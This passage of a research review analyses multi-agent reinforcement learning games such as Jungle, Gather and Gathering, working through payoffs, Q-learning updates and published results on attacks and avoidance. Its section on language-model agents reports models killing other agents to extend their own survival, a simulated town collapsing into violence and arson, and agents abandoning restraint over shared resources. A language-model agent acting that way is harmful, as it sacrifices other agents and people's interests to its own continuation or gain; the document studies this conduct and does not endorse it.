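Colouring the grid like a chessboard, so that adjacent cells always differ in colour, explains the pattern. All the eating places around a piece of food have the opposite colour to the food's cell. Two agents that are eating can therefore be adjacent only if their pieces of food are on different colours, 1 or 3 steps apart. If a researcher placed all 12 pieces on one colour, an agent at an eating place would have to move before it could hit another agent at an eating place. Comparing that board with one where the pieces are 3 steps apart would show how much of the fighting depends on agents being able to hit a victim without moving first.

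Crowding also limits how many agents can eat. Twelve separate pieces of food have 48 eating places around them, enough for 20 agents but not for 50. Clustering the food or placing it at the board's edges reduces that number. In the extreme case, 12 pieces packed into a 3 by 4 block would have only 14 places around them, too few even for 20 agents.

With 50 agents, at least two have nowhere to eat, and usually more, because agents have to find and reach the free places. An agent without a place gives up no meal when it attacks, so its net gain from attacking is 2 points rather than 1. It can also stand on a corner cell beside a piece of food whose places are all taken and have two victims in reach. An agent that leaves its place to attack may lose that place to another agent. Adding agents to the same board therefore creates more attackers that give up no meal, but it also gives agents that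 already have a place a stronger reason to stay there.

### How the variants change the dilemma

Several other games combine food with attacks, and one is also called Jungle. They differ in how an attack harms its victim and what the attacker gets for it.

| | Original Jungle | Gather | Survivor | Q-MARL Jungle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for food | +1 per step | +0.5 per hit on food, +5 for eating it | +5 per piece | +1 per step beside food |
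| Attacker's immediate reward | +2 | −0.1 | −0.1 alone, +1 in a group | No attack action |
| Victim's immediate loss | 4 | 1 on death | 1 on death | None |
| What kills an agent | Nothing in the published rules | One hit | Attacks, number not stated | Being next to others three times |
| Food supply | Lasting | Limited | Limited | Permanent |

Scores in Jungle and Gather are not comparable. An agent that always eats earns 1 point per step in Jungle, while one that eats piece after piece without walking averages about 1.4 in Gather. Attack counts are not comparable either, because one attack ends the victim's game in Gather, while in Jungle the victim loses as much reward as it would get from four meals.

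Gather is MAgent2's version of a game that Zheng and colleagues used to demonstrate the original platform. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gather* page, 495 agents compete on a 200 by 200 map for up to 500 steps. An agent has to hit a piece of food five times to eat it. Each hit earns 0.5 points minus the 0.1 penalty for any attack, and eating the food earns another 5. An agent that makes all five hits therefore gets 5 × 0.4 + 5 = 7 points, minus 0.01 per step.

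Hitting another agent earns no reward. An agent next to food gets 0.4 in a single step for hitting the food and −0.1 for killing a neighbour, so the immediate temptation that drives Jungle is missing. Killing benefits the attacker only through the food it frees. The attacker gives up 0.5 by killing instead of hitting food, and a whole piece is worth 7, so ignoring discounting, a kill is worthwhile if it raises the number of pieces the attacker can expect to eat by more than about 0.07. That could easily happen when the last pieces are being eaten, but while food is plentiful, a rival's death may bring no extra food.

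Gather also gives agents a reason to strike first, because killing a neighbour removes the threat it poses. In Jungle, hitting back doesn't reduce the damage. Fear and greed can therefore differ in Gather, but not in Jungle's one-step game. However, the group's total reward is a poor measure of restraint. Once the food has gone, a kill immediately lowers the two agents' combined reward by 1.1 points but presumably ends the victim's penalty of 0.01 per step, so a kill with more than 110 steps left would raise the total.

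*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses Survivor, a game adapted from MAgent that rewards agents for attacking together. The main text is inconsistent about whether killing earns a reward or a penalty. The appendix lists a reward of −0.1 for attacking another agent and +1 for doing so as part of a group. In MAgent's rule language, a builder could express the group attack as the combined event "a attacks c and b attacks c", with a and b as receivers of the reward.

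If two agents are enough to form a group, two potential attackers face a Stag Hunt in which cooperating means harming a third agent. Each gets 1 when both attack, and a lone attacker gets −0.1 while the other gets 0, so each does best by doing what the other does. The group attack is not negative-sum in immediate reward, because the two attackers gain 2 points between them and the victim loses 1 if it dies. The victim also loses the food it would have eaten later, but food is limited, so other agents may eat it instead.

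Attacks in Survivor reach all eight surrounding cells, including the diagonal ones. Two agents on neighbouring sides of the same food can therefore attack each other, so an isolated piece of food gives little of the protection it does in Jungle. Eating earns 5 points and attacking earns 1, which favours rushing for food when some is near.

Survivor's scores are hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues report an average reward of 946 for games with 230 agents. This is far too high for a single agent, so it is presumably the whole group's total, averaged over games. But the board holds only 800 points of food (160 pieces worth 5 points each), so the rest must have come from group attacks or from something the published rules omit.

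In Vo and Lin's Q-MARL version of Jungle, contact counts equally against both agents and rewards neither, so there are no attackers in the usual sense. An agent could still benefit if a rival died and left a place beside the food, but it would have to use up its own limited number of contacts to cause that death. Agents therefore have little incentive to exploit each other, and the task is closer to avoiding collisions in a crowd.

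The difficulty of that problem depends on what "adjacent" means, which Vo and Lin do not define. If it means sharing a side, four agents can safely eat from one isolated piece of food indefinitely. If it includes diagonal neighbours, as the 3 by 3 field of view might suggest, agents on neighbouring sides of the food would kill each other within three steps. Only two agents, on opposite sides, could eat from a piece safely, and 12 pieces would feed 24 agents instead of 48.

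## How self-interested learning leads to mutual harm

In the original Jungle, an agent that learns only from its own reward cannot directly learn how much its attacks harm others, because the victim's loss of 4 appears only in the victim's own training data.

### One attack in the Q-learning update

In this example, two agents stand side by side, each next to its own piece of food. Each agent currently estimates the value of eating and of attacking at 25, and estimates the value of its best next action at 25 too. The first agent attacks while the second eats. The table shows the two updates when the discount factor is 0.96 and each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards its target.

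| | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Attack | Eat |
| Reward | 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Target | 2 + 0.96 × 25 = 26 | −3 + 0.96 × 25 = 21 |
| Old estimate for the action | 25 | 25 |
| New estimate for the action | 25.1 | 24.6 |

After an attack, the attacker values attacking slightly more, and the victim values eating less, at least next to a neighbour, although eating did not cause the loss. The attacker's learning target does not include the victim's reward, so the attacker would not learn to account for the victim's loss however often it repeated the attack.

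The loss counts against whichever action the victim took. If the victim had been attacking too, its target would have been 2 − 4 + 24 = 22, and the 4 points would have counted against attacking instead of eating. If a neighbour attacks equally often whatever the agent does, both estimates eventually include the same expected loss, and attacking stays ahead by 1 point, as in the payoff matrix.

The estimated advantage of attacking over eating can be larger before an agent's value estimates settle. An agent that mostly eats also takes most of its hits while eating, so its estimated value of eating falls first. Its estimated value of attacking stays too high until it has attacked often enough with a hostile neighbour beside it.

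### Why a shared network does not solve the problem

It might seem that one network trained on both agents' experience would notice that the attack does more harm than good. The reason it doesn't is in the quantity that training minimizes. For N agents, Jiang and colleagues use the average squared error

L = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − Q(oᵢ, aᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is agent i's target and contains only agent i's reward. (They also average over a batch of stored time steps.) The attack above gives the network two errors to correct: its estimate for attacking was 1 too low, and its estimate for eating was 4 too high. It has a separate output for each action, so it can correct both without ever adding the two rewards together. The loss measures how well the network predicts rewards, not how high the rewards are. A network that perfectly predicted the attacker's gain and the victim's loss would have nothing left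 to learn from the attack.

In this example, sharing a network even strengthens the preference for attacking. With separate networks, the estimated value of attacking relative to eating rises by 0.1 for the attacker and 0.4 for the victim. If a shared network treats the two positions as the same situation, it combines these changes, and the relative value of attacking rises by 0.5 for both agents. This extra increase should fade as the network also trains on cases where attackers are hit. The lasting 1-point margin in favor of attacking remains, and removing it would require including the victim's loss in the attacker's own target, as reward sharing does.

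### How retaliation can reach the attacker's estimate

If the victim hits back, the loss can lower the attacker's estimate for attacking in two stages. Suppose the victim strikes on the next step, when the attacker has gone back to eating. The loss first lowers the attacker's estimate for eating in that situation, eventually from 25 to 21. When the attacker attacks again, the update target uses this lower estimate as the value of the best next action, so the estimate for attacking falls towards 2 + 0.96 × 21 = 22.16, below the 25 for eating peacefully.

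This works only if the agent can tell the situation after an attack from the situation after a meal. It often can't, because its view in Jungle holds no record of past attacks. If nobody moves and the food lasts, the view is the same whether the agent has just eaten or just attacked. Both targets then include the same value for the best next action, so they differ only in immediate reward, by 2 − 1 = 1, however often the neighbour strikes. The agent learns that its position is bad, but not that its own attacks made it bad.

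MAgent can include an agent's last reward in what it observes, so an agent that sees it has just earned 2 points can learn to expect a hit. For an agent beside food, attacking is no longer worthwhile if it raises the chance of being hit on the next step by more than about 26 percentage points, since 0.96 × 4 × 0.26 is about 1. But the observation includes only the last step's reward. If the victim waits five steps before hitting back, the attacker needs a longer memory, or some visible change on the board, to connect the two events.

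### Why the estimates do not settle

Even a correct estimate goes out of date when the other agents change their policies. The table gives the discounted return to an agent that stays beside its food and one neighbour forever, for different rates of attack by that neighbour.

| Share of steps in which the neighbour attacks | Agent always eats | Agent always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
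| 0.25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | −25 | 0 |
| 1 | −75 | −50 |

The agent's own choice changes the result by 25 points in every row, while the neighbour's policy changes it by 100. Most of what the agent is trying to estimate therefore depends on the neighbour's policy, which it doesn't control and which is changing at the same time.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, mutual harm begins with accidental attacks. At the start of training, agents act at random in 60 per cent of steps. Each random action is one of four moves or four attacks, so an agent hits a particular neighbour by chance in 0.6/8 = 7.5 per cent of steps. Eating beside such a neighbour brings 0.7 points per step on average instead of 1. As random actions become rarer, more of the hits come from learned attacks, and the hit rate then depends on how far agents have learned to attack.

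Old data slow the correction, because the network learns from a store of up to 200,000 past time steps. If training games last 120 steps, as the test games do, the 2,000 training games produce 240,000 steps, and the store would still hold five-sixths of them at the end of training. Much of this data would come from when neighbours had quite different policies. It would include many peaceful victims that have since learned to fight or leave, so attacks can look profitable.

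After training with 20 agents, ordinary Q-learners with a shared network attacked an average of 7.35 times each in a 120-step game. On average, each agent gained about 15 points from its own attacks and lost about 29 to other agents' attacks. Jiang and colleagues describe sneak attacks and fierce conflict among these agents. Still, each agent attacked on only about one step in sixteen. Under the one-step analysis, an agent attacks whenever a victim is in reach, so the agents probably spent most of their time out of one another's reach.

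### Gathering, where an attack pays only through food

Jungle rewards agents for attacking, so it isn't surprising that they learn to do it. The experiments on the game Gathering in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* show that agents can also learn to attack when attacking gives no direct reward.

Two agents collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time, but neither agent gains or loses any points directly. The only benefit of firing is that the shooter has the apples to itself while the rival is away.

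Leibo and colleagues gave each agent its own Q-network and trained the pair for 40 million steps. They varied how long apples took to grow back, which controls scarcity, and how long a removed agent stayed out. They measured aggression as the rate of beam use while both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate of beam use, it almost always increased it.

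They then played peaceful policies against aggressive ones. Most of the settings that produced a social dilemma produced a prisoner's dilemma, in which both greed and fear motivate aggression. Greed came from the chance to take all the apples. Fear arose because an agent that never fires gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone. Firing back therefore gives some protection, unlike hitting back in Jungle.

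A rough calculation shows why scarcity and removal time matter. Suppose two agents normally share the apples equally, and one spends two steps shooting the other. The shooter then also gets the rival's half until the rival returns. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which still uses Gathering as a test game, sets the removal at 25 steps. Shooting is then worthwhile, because the agent spends two steps to double its apples for 25. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, however, the shooter gains nothing, because the rival wasn't taking any apples it could have used.

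The benefit also comes after the time spent chasing and aiming, so it is worth less to an agent that discounts the future more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, the 25 steps count as about 22. With a factor of 0.9, they count as only 7.5, which leaves less to make up for the time spent. In the experiments, agents that discounted the future less were indeed more aggressive, except when apples were very abundant, where they did not learn to attack at any discount factor tested.

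Larger networks also led to more aggression in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, which hardly requires attention to the other agent. In Wolfpack, where hunting together is the harder skill, larger networks led to more cooperation. A bigger store of past experience, however, made Gathering agents less aggressive. The researchers suggest that the extra experience helps agents more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

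*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the idea that attacking depends on perception and skill. Its agents receive no reward. They eat, reproduce and pass on mutated copies of their networks, and an agent that kills another can eat the resources the victim was carrying. Agents with vision evolved better attacking behaviour than agents without it, and did so more reliably in large worlds.

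These findings do not carry over directly to Jungle, because an attack there pays 2 points at once.

- Plentiful food removes the motive to attack in Gathering. In Jungle, an agent beside food still earns 1 point more by hitting a neighbour in reach, however much food there is.
- Heavy discounting makes Gathering agents more peaceful. In Jungle, it would leave the immediate gain untouched and make later retaliation count for less, so it could make agents more aggressive. Jiang and colleagues used only one discount factor in Jungle, so their results can't test this.
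- Aiming is hard in Gathering. In Jungle, an agent attacks a neighbour with the same action that it uses to eat, so a small network is unlikely to prevent attacks.

A designer who wanted less fighting could therefore add apples in Gathering, but in Jungle would have to change the rewards or separate the agents.

### Food shortage and crowding

Scarcity can still lead to more attacks in Jungle, because an agent with no food in reach doesn't miss a meal by attacking. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of this. They trained networks with 20 agents and 12 pieces of food, then ran them with 50 agents on the same board, with the same amount of food and no further training. The figures below come from the 2019 version of their paper. CommNet is a network in which each agent also receives the average of the others' messages.

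| Method | Attacks per agent, 20 agents | Attacks per agent, 50 agents | Average reward per step, 20 agents | Average reward per step, 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 7.35 | 9.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| CommNet | 5.44 | 6.35 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Attacks per agent rose by 23 per cent with ordinary Q-learning and by 17 per cent with CommNet. Food per agent fell by 60 per cent, but each agent also had about two and a half times as many others around it, so the extra attacks may come from more frequent meetings rather than scarcer food. Attacks per agent rose much less than the number of potential victims. Because the networks never trained with 50 agents, the result shows how trained agents behave in a larger group but doesn't show what they would learn under shortage. A cleaner test would keep 20 agents, reduce the amount of food and train again.

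The other grid-world evidence has similar problems. In MAgent's Gather, where a kill benefits an agent only by freeing food or removing a threat, Zheng and colleagues found that trained agents first rushed to the food, then tried to kill each other when two of them came close. This resembles Gathering, but the paper only describes a demonstration. It gives no counts and doesn't compare behavior with more and less food.

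Khan and colleagues compare two population sizes in Survivor, each with 160 pieces of food. With about 225 agents (their results table gives 230), the agents gathered food without killing each other, and 227 were alive at the end. With 630 agents, those near the food rushed to it while those farther away started killing. On average, 490 survived, so about 22 per cent died. The agents ate all the food in both cases.

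The pattern fits the idea that agents attack when they have little chance of eating. But adding agents again increases crowding as well as reducing the food for each agent, and Survivor's published rules reward group attacks, which are easier to arrange in a crowd. Khan and colleagues also state their training goal as the total reward of all agents, so the game does not isolate the effect of self-interest. Of these experiments, only Gathering varies the food supply while keeping the number of agents fixed, and it has just two agents.

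### Language-model agents that can attack

Since 2025, several researchers have put language models in grid worlds where they can attack for food or territory. A program describes the situation in words, and the model replies with an action. The model's weights don't change during play, so any aggression comes from its earlier training, the prompt and whatever notes it keeps. These experiments therefore don't test the Q-learning update, but they can show whether scarcity and self-interest produce similar behaviour without it.

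In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent used 1 unit per step if it stayed still and 2 if it moved, and it died when it ran out. The prompt included the rule that an agent could kill another to get its energy, but it set no goal, not even survival. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

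The results also depended on the wording. When the researchers added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and six trials are too few to be confident about that drop.

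An attack in this game is more like a transfer of energy than like an attack in Jungle. If the killer takes all its victim's energy, it can survive about 40 steps instead of 20, so the two agents' combined lifespan stays roughly the same. The test shows that some models will kill to live longer, but not that they would destroy more than they gain.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity directly. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared a 9 by 9 grid for up to 60 turns. Eight food sites each produced 3 units per turn, and every agent had to consume a fixed amount of food each turn, called upkeep, or die. An attack damaged another agent in the same cell and used up one of the attacker's tokens. The second column of the table, calculated from these rules, gives the number of agents the food could support if they collected all of it.

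| Upkeep per turn | Agents the food could support | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Attacks fell as food became scarcer, the opposite of the result in Gathering, mainly because agents died before they could fight. Pasichnyk counts 648 actions at an upkeep of 2 and 201 at an upkeep of 7, so attacks made up roughly one action in eight at the lower upkeep and one in eleven at the higher. Agents were about as aggressive in both cases, but at the higher upkeep there were fewer of them and they had less time to attack. Any study that counts attacks in a game where agents can die has to correct for this.

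The mildest setting is the most relevant to mutual harm. It had enough food to keep 12 agents alive, but only three or four survived, after about 80 attacks. Fighting probably explains part of the gap, but poor foraging could too, and Pasichnyk doesn't separate the causes of death. Each setting had a single run, except at an upkeep of 2. No setting had enough food for all 16 agents, so the experiment has no comparison case with plentiful food.

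Differences between models can be as large as differences between environments. In *Emergence World* (2026), which ran simulated towns of language-model agents, violence and arson broke out in the town running on Grok, and all ten agents died within four days, while all ten survived in another town. Instructions also affect behavior. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) told agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society how widely to care about others, and let them rob and fight. Over 20 runs, the agents told to care only about themselves did badly, while those told to care about everyone, or about those who did the same, survived most consistently. Agents in that world can die out, so selection can work against aggression, whereas a habitual attacker in Jungle keeps contributing training data for as long as the game lasts.

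The most recent of these experiments, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested eight much stronger models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in an orchard shared by five agents. An eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby, so agents that pick every apple end the supply. An agent can also zap another, which sends the victim back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. As in Gathering, a zap earns no points, and the attacker benefits only from the apples the victim would have eaten.

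Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents zapped each other, but one prompt they print, from a team of GPT-6-Sol agents, shows that a single agent had been hit three times by step 40 of a 400-step trial. The harm they measured came from overpicking. Every team stripped the orchard before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and scored 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models.

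These agents could keep notes across five trials in the same orchard, so they learned from experience in a limited sense, but this did not make them more restrained. The Claude teams' orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner after that. From the third trial on, the agents concluded in almost all their notes that saving apples didn't benefit them because others would take them. When Guo and colleagues put one Claude agent in a team with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as early as it did in those models' own teams.

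## How fear of attack leads to mutual avoidance

The payoff matrix for two agents at their food gave each only two choices, eating or attacking. On the board, an agent can also walk away, and it does better by leaving if it would lose more from hits than it would gain from food. "Fear" here means that an agent has learned a low value for being near others. When many agents learn such values, the group loses most of its reward because food goes uneaten.

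### Adding the choice to stay away

Suppose staying away earns 0, and an agent beside food has m adjacent agents that each attack it with probability p per step. The agent takes mp hits per step on average, so its expected reward is 1 − 4mp for eating and 2 − 4mp for attacking a victim within reach. Eating beats staying away only if mp is below 1/4, and attacking does so only if mp is below 1/2.

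| Adjacent agents | Eating stops paying when each attacks in | Attacking stops paying when each attacks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of steps | 50% of steps |
| 2 | 12.5% of steps | 25% of steps |
| 3 | 8.3% of steps | 16.7% of steps |

An agent with three neighbours should give up its food even if each of them attacks it only once in twelve steps. Attacking remains worthwhile up to twice the level of danger that eating does. As a place gets more dangerous, agents that only want to eat should therefore leave first, and those that remain are more likely to be there to attack.

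The danger depends on how many agents stay, so the next step is to solve the game for two agents that each have all three choices. The table gives the first agent's reward. An agent that attacks when the other has stayed away hits an empty cell and loses 0.01.

| | Other eats | Other attacks | Other stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eat** | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| **Attack** | 2 | −2 | −0.01 |
| **Stay away** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

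The best reply to eating is attacking, the best reply to attacking is staying away, and the best reply to staying away is eating. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium the agents must mix. Let e, a and s be the probabilities of eating, attacking and staying away. An agent mixes all three only if they are worth the same to it, and staying away is worth 0, so

1 − 4a = 0 and 2e − 2a − 0.01s = 0.

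The first equation gives a = 1/4. With e + a + s = 1, the second gives e ≈ 1/4 and s ≈ 1/2. So in the only symmetric equilibrium, each agent eats about 25 per cent of the time, attacks 25 per cent and stays away about 50 per cent, and its expected reward is 0.

If both agents always ate, each would get 1 point per step. In the mixture, each gets only 0.25 from food. Half of all attacks hit a victim, so successful attacks make up an eighth of all choices. Each one lowers the pair's combined score by 2 points, which averages to a loss of 0.25 per agent per step. Three-quarters of the lost point therefore comes from uneaten food, and a quarter comes from attack damage.

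Changing the rewards changes how often agents choose each action, but their expected reward stays at 0, because every action in the mixture has to be worth the same as staying away. If we ignore the 0.01, the shares of attacking, eating and staying away are a = f/h, e = f/g − f/h and s = 1 − f/g, as long as f < g < h. Doubling the harm, h, to 8 halves the attacks and raises the share of eating to 3/8, but agents still stay away half the time. Raising the reward for attacking, g, to 3 doesn't change how often agents attack, but it raises the share of staying away to 2/3 and cuts eating to 1/12.

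This reasoning assumes that an agent that stays away avoids being attacked, which is true on the board only if it is already out of reach. If the simulator resolves attacks before moves, an agent that steps away in the same step still loses 4. An agent that stops eating but remains next to its neighbours does even worse, since it takes the same hits and earns nothing. Agents therefore have to keep their distance from each other to avoid attacks, and where the pieces of food are close together, that usually means staying away from the food too. Attacks are less of a risk at an isolated piece, where agents can't hit each other without moving first.

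### How random exploration teaches avoidance

Agents can learn to avoid each other before any of them has learned to attack. At the start of training, with an exploration rate of 0.6, an agent hits a given neighbour by accident in 7.5 per cent of steps. An agent with three neighbours therefore takes 0.225 hits per step on average and loses 0.9 points to them, which reduces its net reward for eating from 1 point per step to 0.1.

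That is barely better than staying away. If each neighbour also attacked deliberately in just 1 per cent of steps, the reward for eating would be negative, while attacking would still earn about 1 point. Early on, an agent in a crowd therefore gets almost no reward from eating but does get rewarded for attacking others.

The accidental hits become rarer as the exploration rate falls during training. For several of the methods they trained, Yi and colleagues list a decay factor of 0.996 and a floor of 0.01 for this rate. If the factor applies once per game, the rate halves after about 170 games and reaches the floor after about 1,000, halfway through the 2,000 training games. Eating beside three neighbours that attack only by accident brings 0.55 points per step when the rate has halved and more than 0.98 when it reaches the floor.

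However, avoidance can outlast the danger that caused it. An agent that stays away from crowded food gets no new evidence about how dangerous it is to eat there, and a single random action rarely takes the agent there because the trip requires several moves in a row. Parameter sharing should weaken this effect, because when one agent eats safely beside others, the estimate of the danger improves for all of them. The strength of the effect in Jungle is unknown because the published results don't track the agents' estimates during training.

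Jiang and colleagues saw avoidance develop in their version of Battle, where 20 learning agents face 12 stronger enemies. Agents trained by ordinary Q-learning or with CommNet first learned to gather in a corner to escape attack, which initially brought a relatively high reward. But agents on the outside of the group still took hits, and learning from those losses made the whole population more passive. In test games of 300 steps, the CommNet agents killed 7 enemies and the ordinary Q-learners 2, while the best method killed 220. The enemies in Battle followed a policy trained in advance, so the danger was lasting, whereas in Jungle the danger comes from the learners themselves and would disappear if they all stopped attacking.

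### Missed meals in the first Jungle results

The results Jiang and colleagues published in 2020 can be used to estimate how much reward their agents lost in each way. They compared an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) with three methods that give an agent some information about others: CommNet; MFQ, which uses the average action of nearby agents; and their own DGN, which combines neighbours' observations. They trained all four methods with 20 agents and 12 pieces of food, then tested them over 30 games of 120 steps.

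The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the other two follow from the reward table. Each attack lowers the agents' total reward by 2, so adding 2 points per attack back to an agent's reward for the whole game gives roughly the number of meals it ate.

| Method | Mean reward per step | Attacks per agent per game | Net loss from attacks per agent | Meals per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
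| DGN | 0.66 | 1.14 | 2.3 | 81.5 |
| MFQ | 0.62 | 2.74 | 5.5 | 79.9 |
| CommNet | 0.30 | 5.44 | 10.9 | 46.9 |
| DQN | 0.24 | 7.35 | 14.7 | 43.5 |

DGN agents earned 0.42 more points per step than DQN agents, or 50.4 more points per agent over a 120-step game. DQN agents made 6.21 more attacks each, which accounts for about 12.4 points of the gap. Almost all of the remaining 38 points must be food that the DQN agents didn't eat, because the penalty for hitting empty cells can take at most 1.2 points from an agent per game. The extra attacks can have replaced only about six of those meals, so the DQN agents missed the other 32 or so while they were neither eating nor attacking one another.

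The calculation treats both published figures as averages per agent. The 2020 paper doesn't state this, but the 2019 version averages reward over all agents and time steps, and attacks over all agents. If the attack figures were instead totals for all 20 agents, attacks would account for only 0.6 points of the gap, and missed food would account for nearly all of it.

A shortage of food can't explain why the DQN agents ate only about 870 meals between them, because 50 agents with the same networks ate about 2,100 from the same amount of food. Jiang and colleagues describe hesitation as typical of both DQN and CommNet agents, which suggests that fear of attack kept them from eating. But they don't measure how often agents hesitated, and two calculations suggest that fear is not the whole explanation.

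Even if every hit had landed on an agent that was eating, DQN agents would have taken only 7.35/43.5 ≈ 0.17 hits per meal. This is below the threshold of 1/4, so eating was still better on average than staying away. Either the agents were more cautious than the danger justified, or the danger was concentrated in a few crowded places. The second is hard to rule out, because the count leaves out hits that agents avoided by staying away from those places.

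In the test with 50 agents, the board was far more crowded and each DQN agent took more hits, yet it still ate about 42 meals, compared with 43.5 in the less crowded test. If neighbours were the main obstacle to eating, meals should have fallen further. Agents may have missed some of the food because they foraged poorly. Each agent sees only a small part of the board, but a DGN agent can also use what its neighbours see, which could help it find food as well as avoid conflict.

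### Methods whose agents almost stop eating

Agents avoided each other far more completely under some of the methods that Yi and colleagues tested on the same version of Jungle. They trained each method five times. The table also gives results from their traffic game, where each agent controls the lights at one junction in a 6 by 6 grid of streets and agents cannot attack each other. The traffic figure is the average number of red lights a vehicle waits at per junction, so lower is better.

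| Method | Reward per step in Jungle | Red lights per vehicle per junction |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| QMIX | 0.04 | 5.94 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 |
| ConseNet | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| NeurComm | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In NeurComm, agents pass messages to their neighbours, and the information spreads through the network with a delay. Each agent also trains on a mixture of rewards. In Jungle, its own reward had about three times the weight of any one neighbour's. Yi and colleagues think NeurComm failed in Jungle because the agents keep moving. An agent's three nearest neighbours change, so the delayed information never forms a stable pattern.

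ConseNet gives each agent its own estimate of the whole group's future reward, and neighbours repeatedly bring their estimates closer together. The method assumes that every agent sees the full state. In Jungle, an agent sees only part of the board, and the information it receives from its neighbours varies in content and order. Yi and colleagues blame this for the poor result.

LIO lets each agent learn to reward others for their actions. An agent acts to increase its own reward plus the rewards it receives from others. According to Yi and colleagues, LIO agents can't tell one another apart as their neighbours change, so they don't learn which agents to reward for which actions. LIO also requires each agent to model the others' learning, which is difficult with 20 agents.

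The traffic results support the explanation for NeurComm. Junctions don't move, so each agent keeps the same neighbours, and NeurComm did better than DQN there. ConseNet also beat DQN, even though each agent in the traffic game sees only its own junction, so partial observation alone can't explain why ConseNet did so badly in Jungle. LIO did very badly even with fixed neighbours. Yi and colleagues put this down to sensitive settings and unstable incentives, which could also have affected LIO in Jungle.

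Most agents trained with NeurComm, ConseNet or LIO stayed away from the food, which Yi and colleagues interpret as a way to avoid attack. Some still fought and made sneak attacks. The negative scores confirm that attacks continued. Hitting empty cells can lower the average reward by at most 0.01 per step, so NeurComm agents must have attacked each other in at least 2 per cent of steps. Over 120 steps that is at least 2.4 attacks each, close to the figure for MFQ agents, which earned 0.62 per step because they also ate.

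All four scores are close to 0, the value of the equilibrium with three choices. But an agent that does nothing also earns 0, so the scores alone can't show that the agents learned anything like the equilibrium's mix of choices. The descriptions suggest that the agents ate much less than a quarter of the time.

Even DGN agents, which did well with a score of 0.66, showed a milder form of avoidance. They could still be wary of each other and hesitate when two of them were near the same food.

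### Why QMIX is the puzzling case

Agents trained on their own rewards have an obvious reason to fear attack, because each agent takes the full penalty for being hit. QMIX instead trains all agents on the sum of their rewards. Attacking lowers that sum and eating raises it, so the best policy is to eat and never attack. QMIX agents did learn not to attack, but they also mostly stopped eating.

In QMIX, each agent has a network that scores each of its possible actions. During training, a second network combines the scores of the chosen actions into an estimate of the group's total future reward. This second network must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's score never lowers the estimated total. As *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, each agent can then pick its own highest-scoring action, and together these choices are the best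 joint action according to the estimate. However, QMIX can't correctly represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does in the same step.

Yi and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. One is that QMIX learned that attacking usually lowers the total reward, and so avoided eating as well as attacking. The other is that the value of joint actions for 20 agents may have been too hard to learn. They also mention overgeneralisation, a general weakness of such methods, but they don't connect it to Jungle, so whether it explains this result is conjecture.

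### Overgeneralisation in a small example

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines relative overgeneralisation as agents undervaluing the best joint action and settling for a worse one. It happens when an action works very well if the other agents do their part but badly if they don't. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it with the Climb Game, where one action earns a high reward only if all agents choose it, while two others earn less but need no precise coordination.

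*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses a harsher game whose arithmetic is easy to follow. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the reward shown.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

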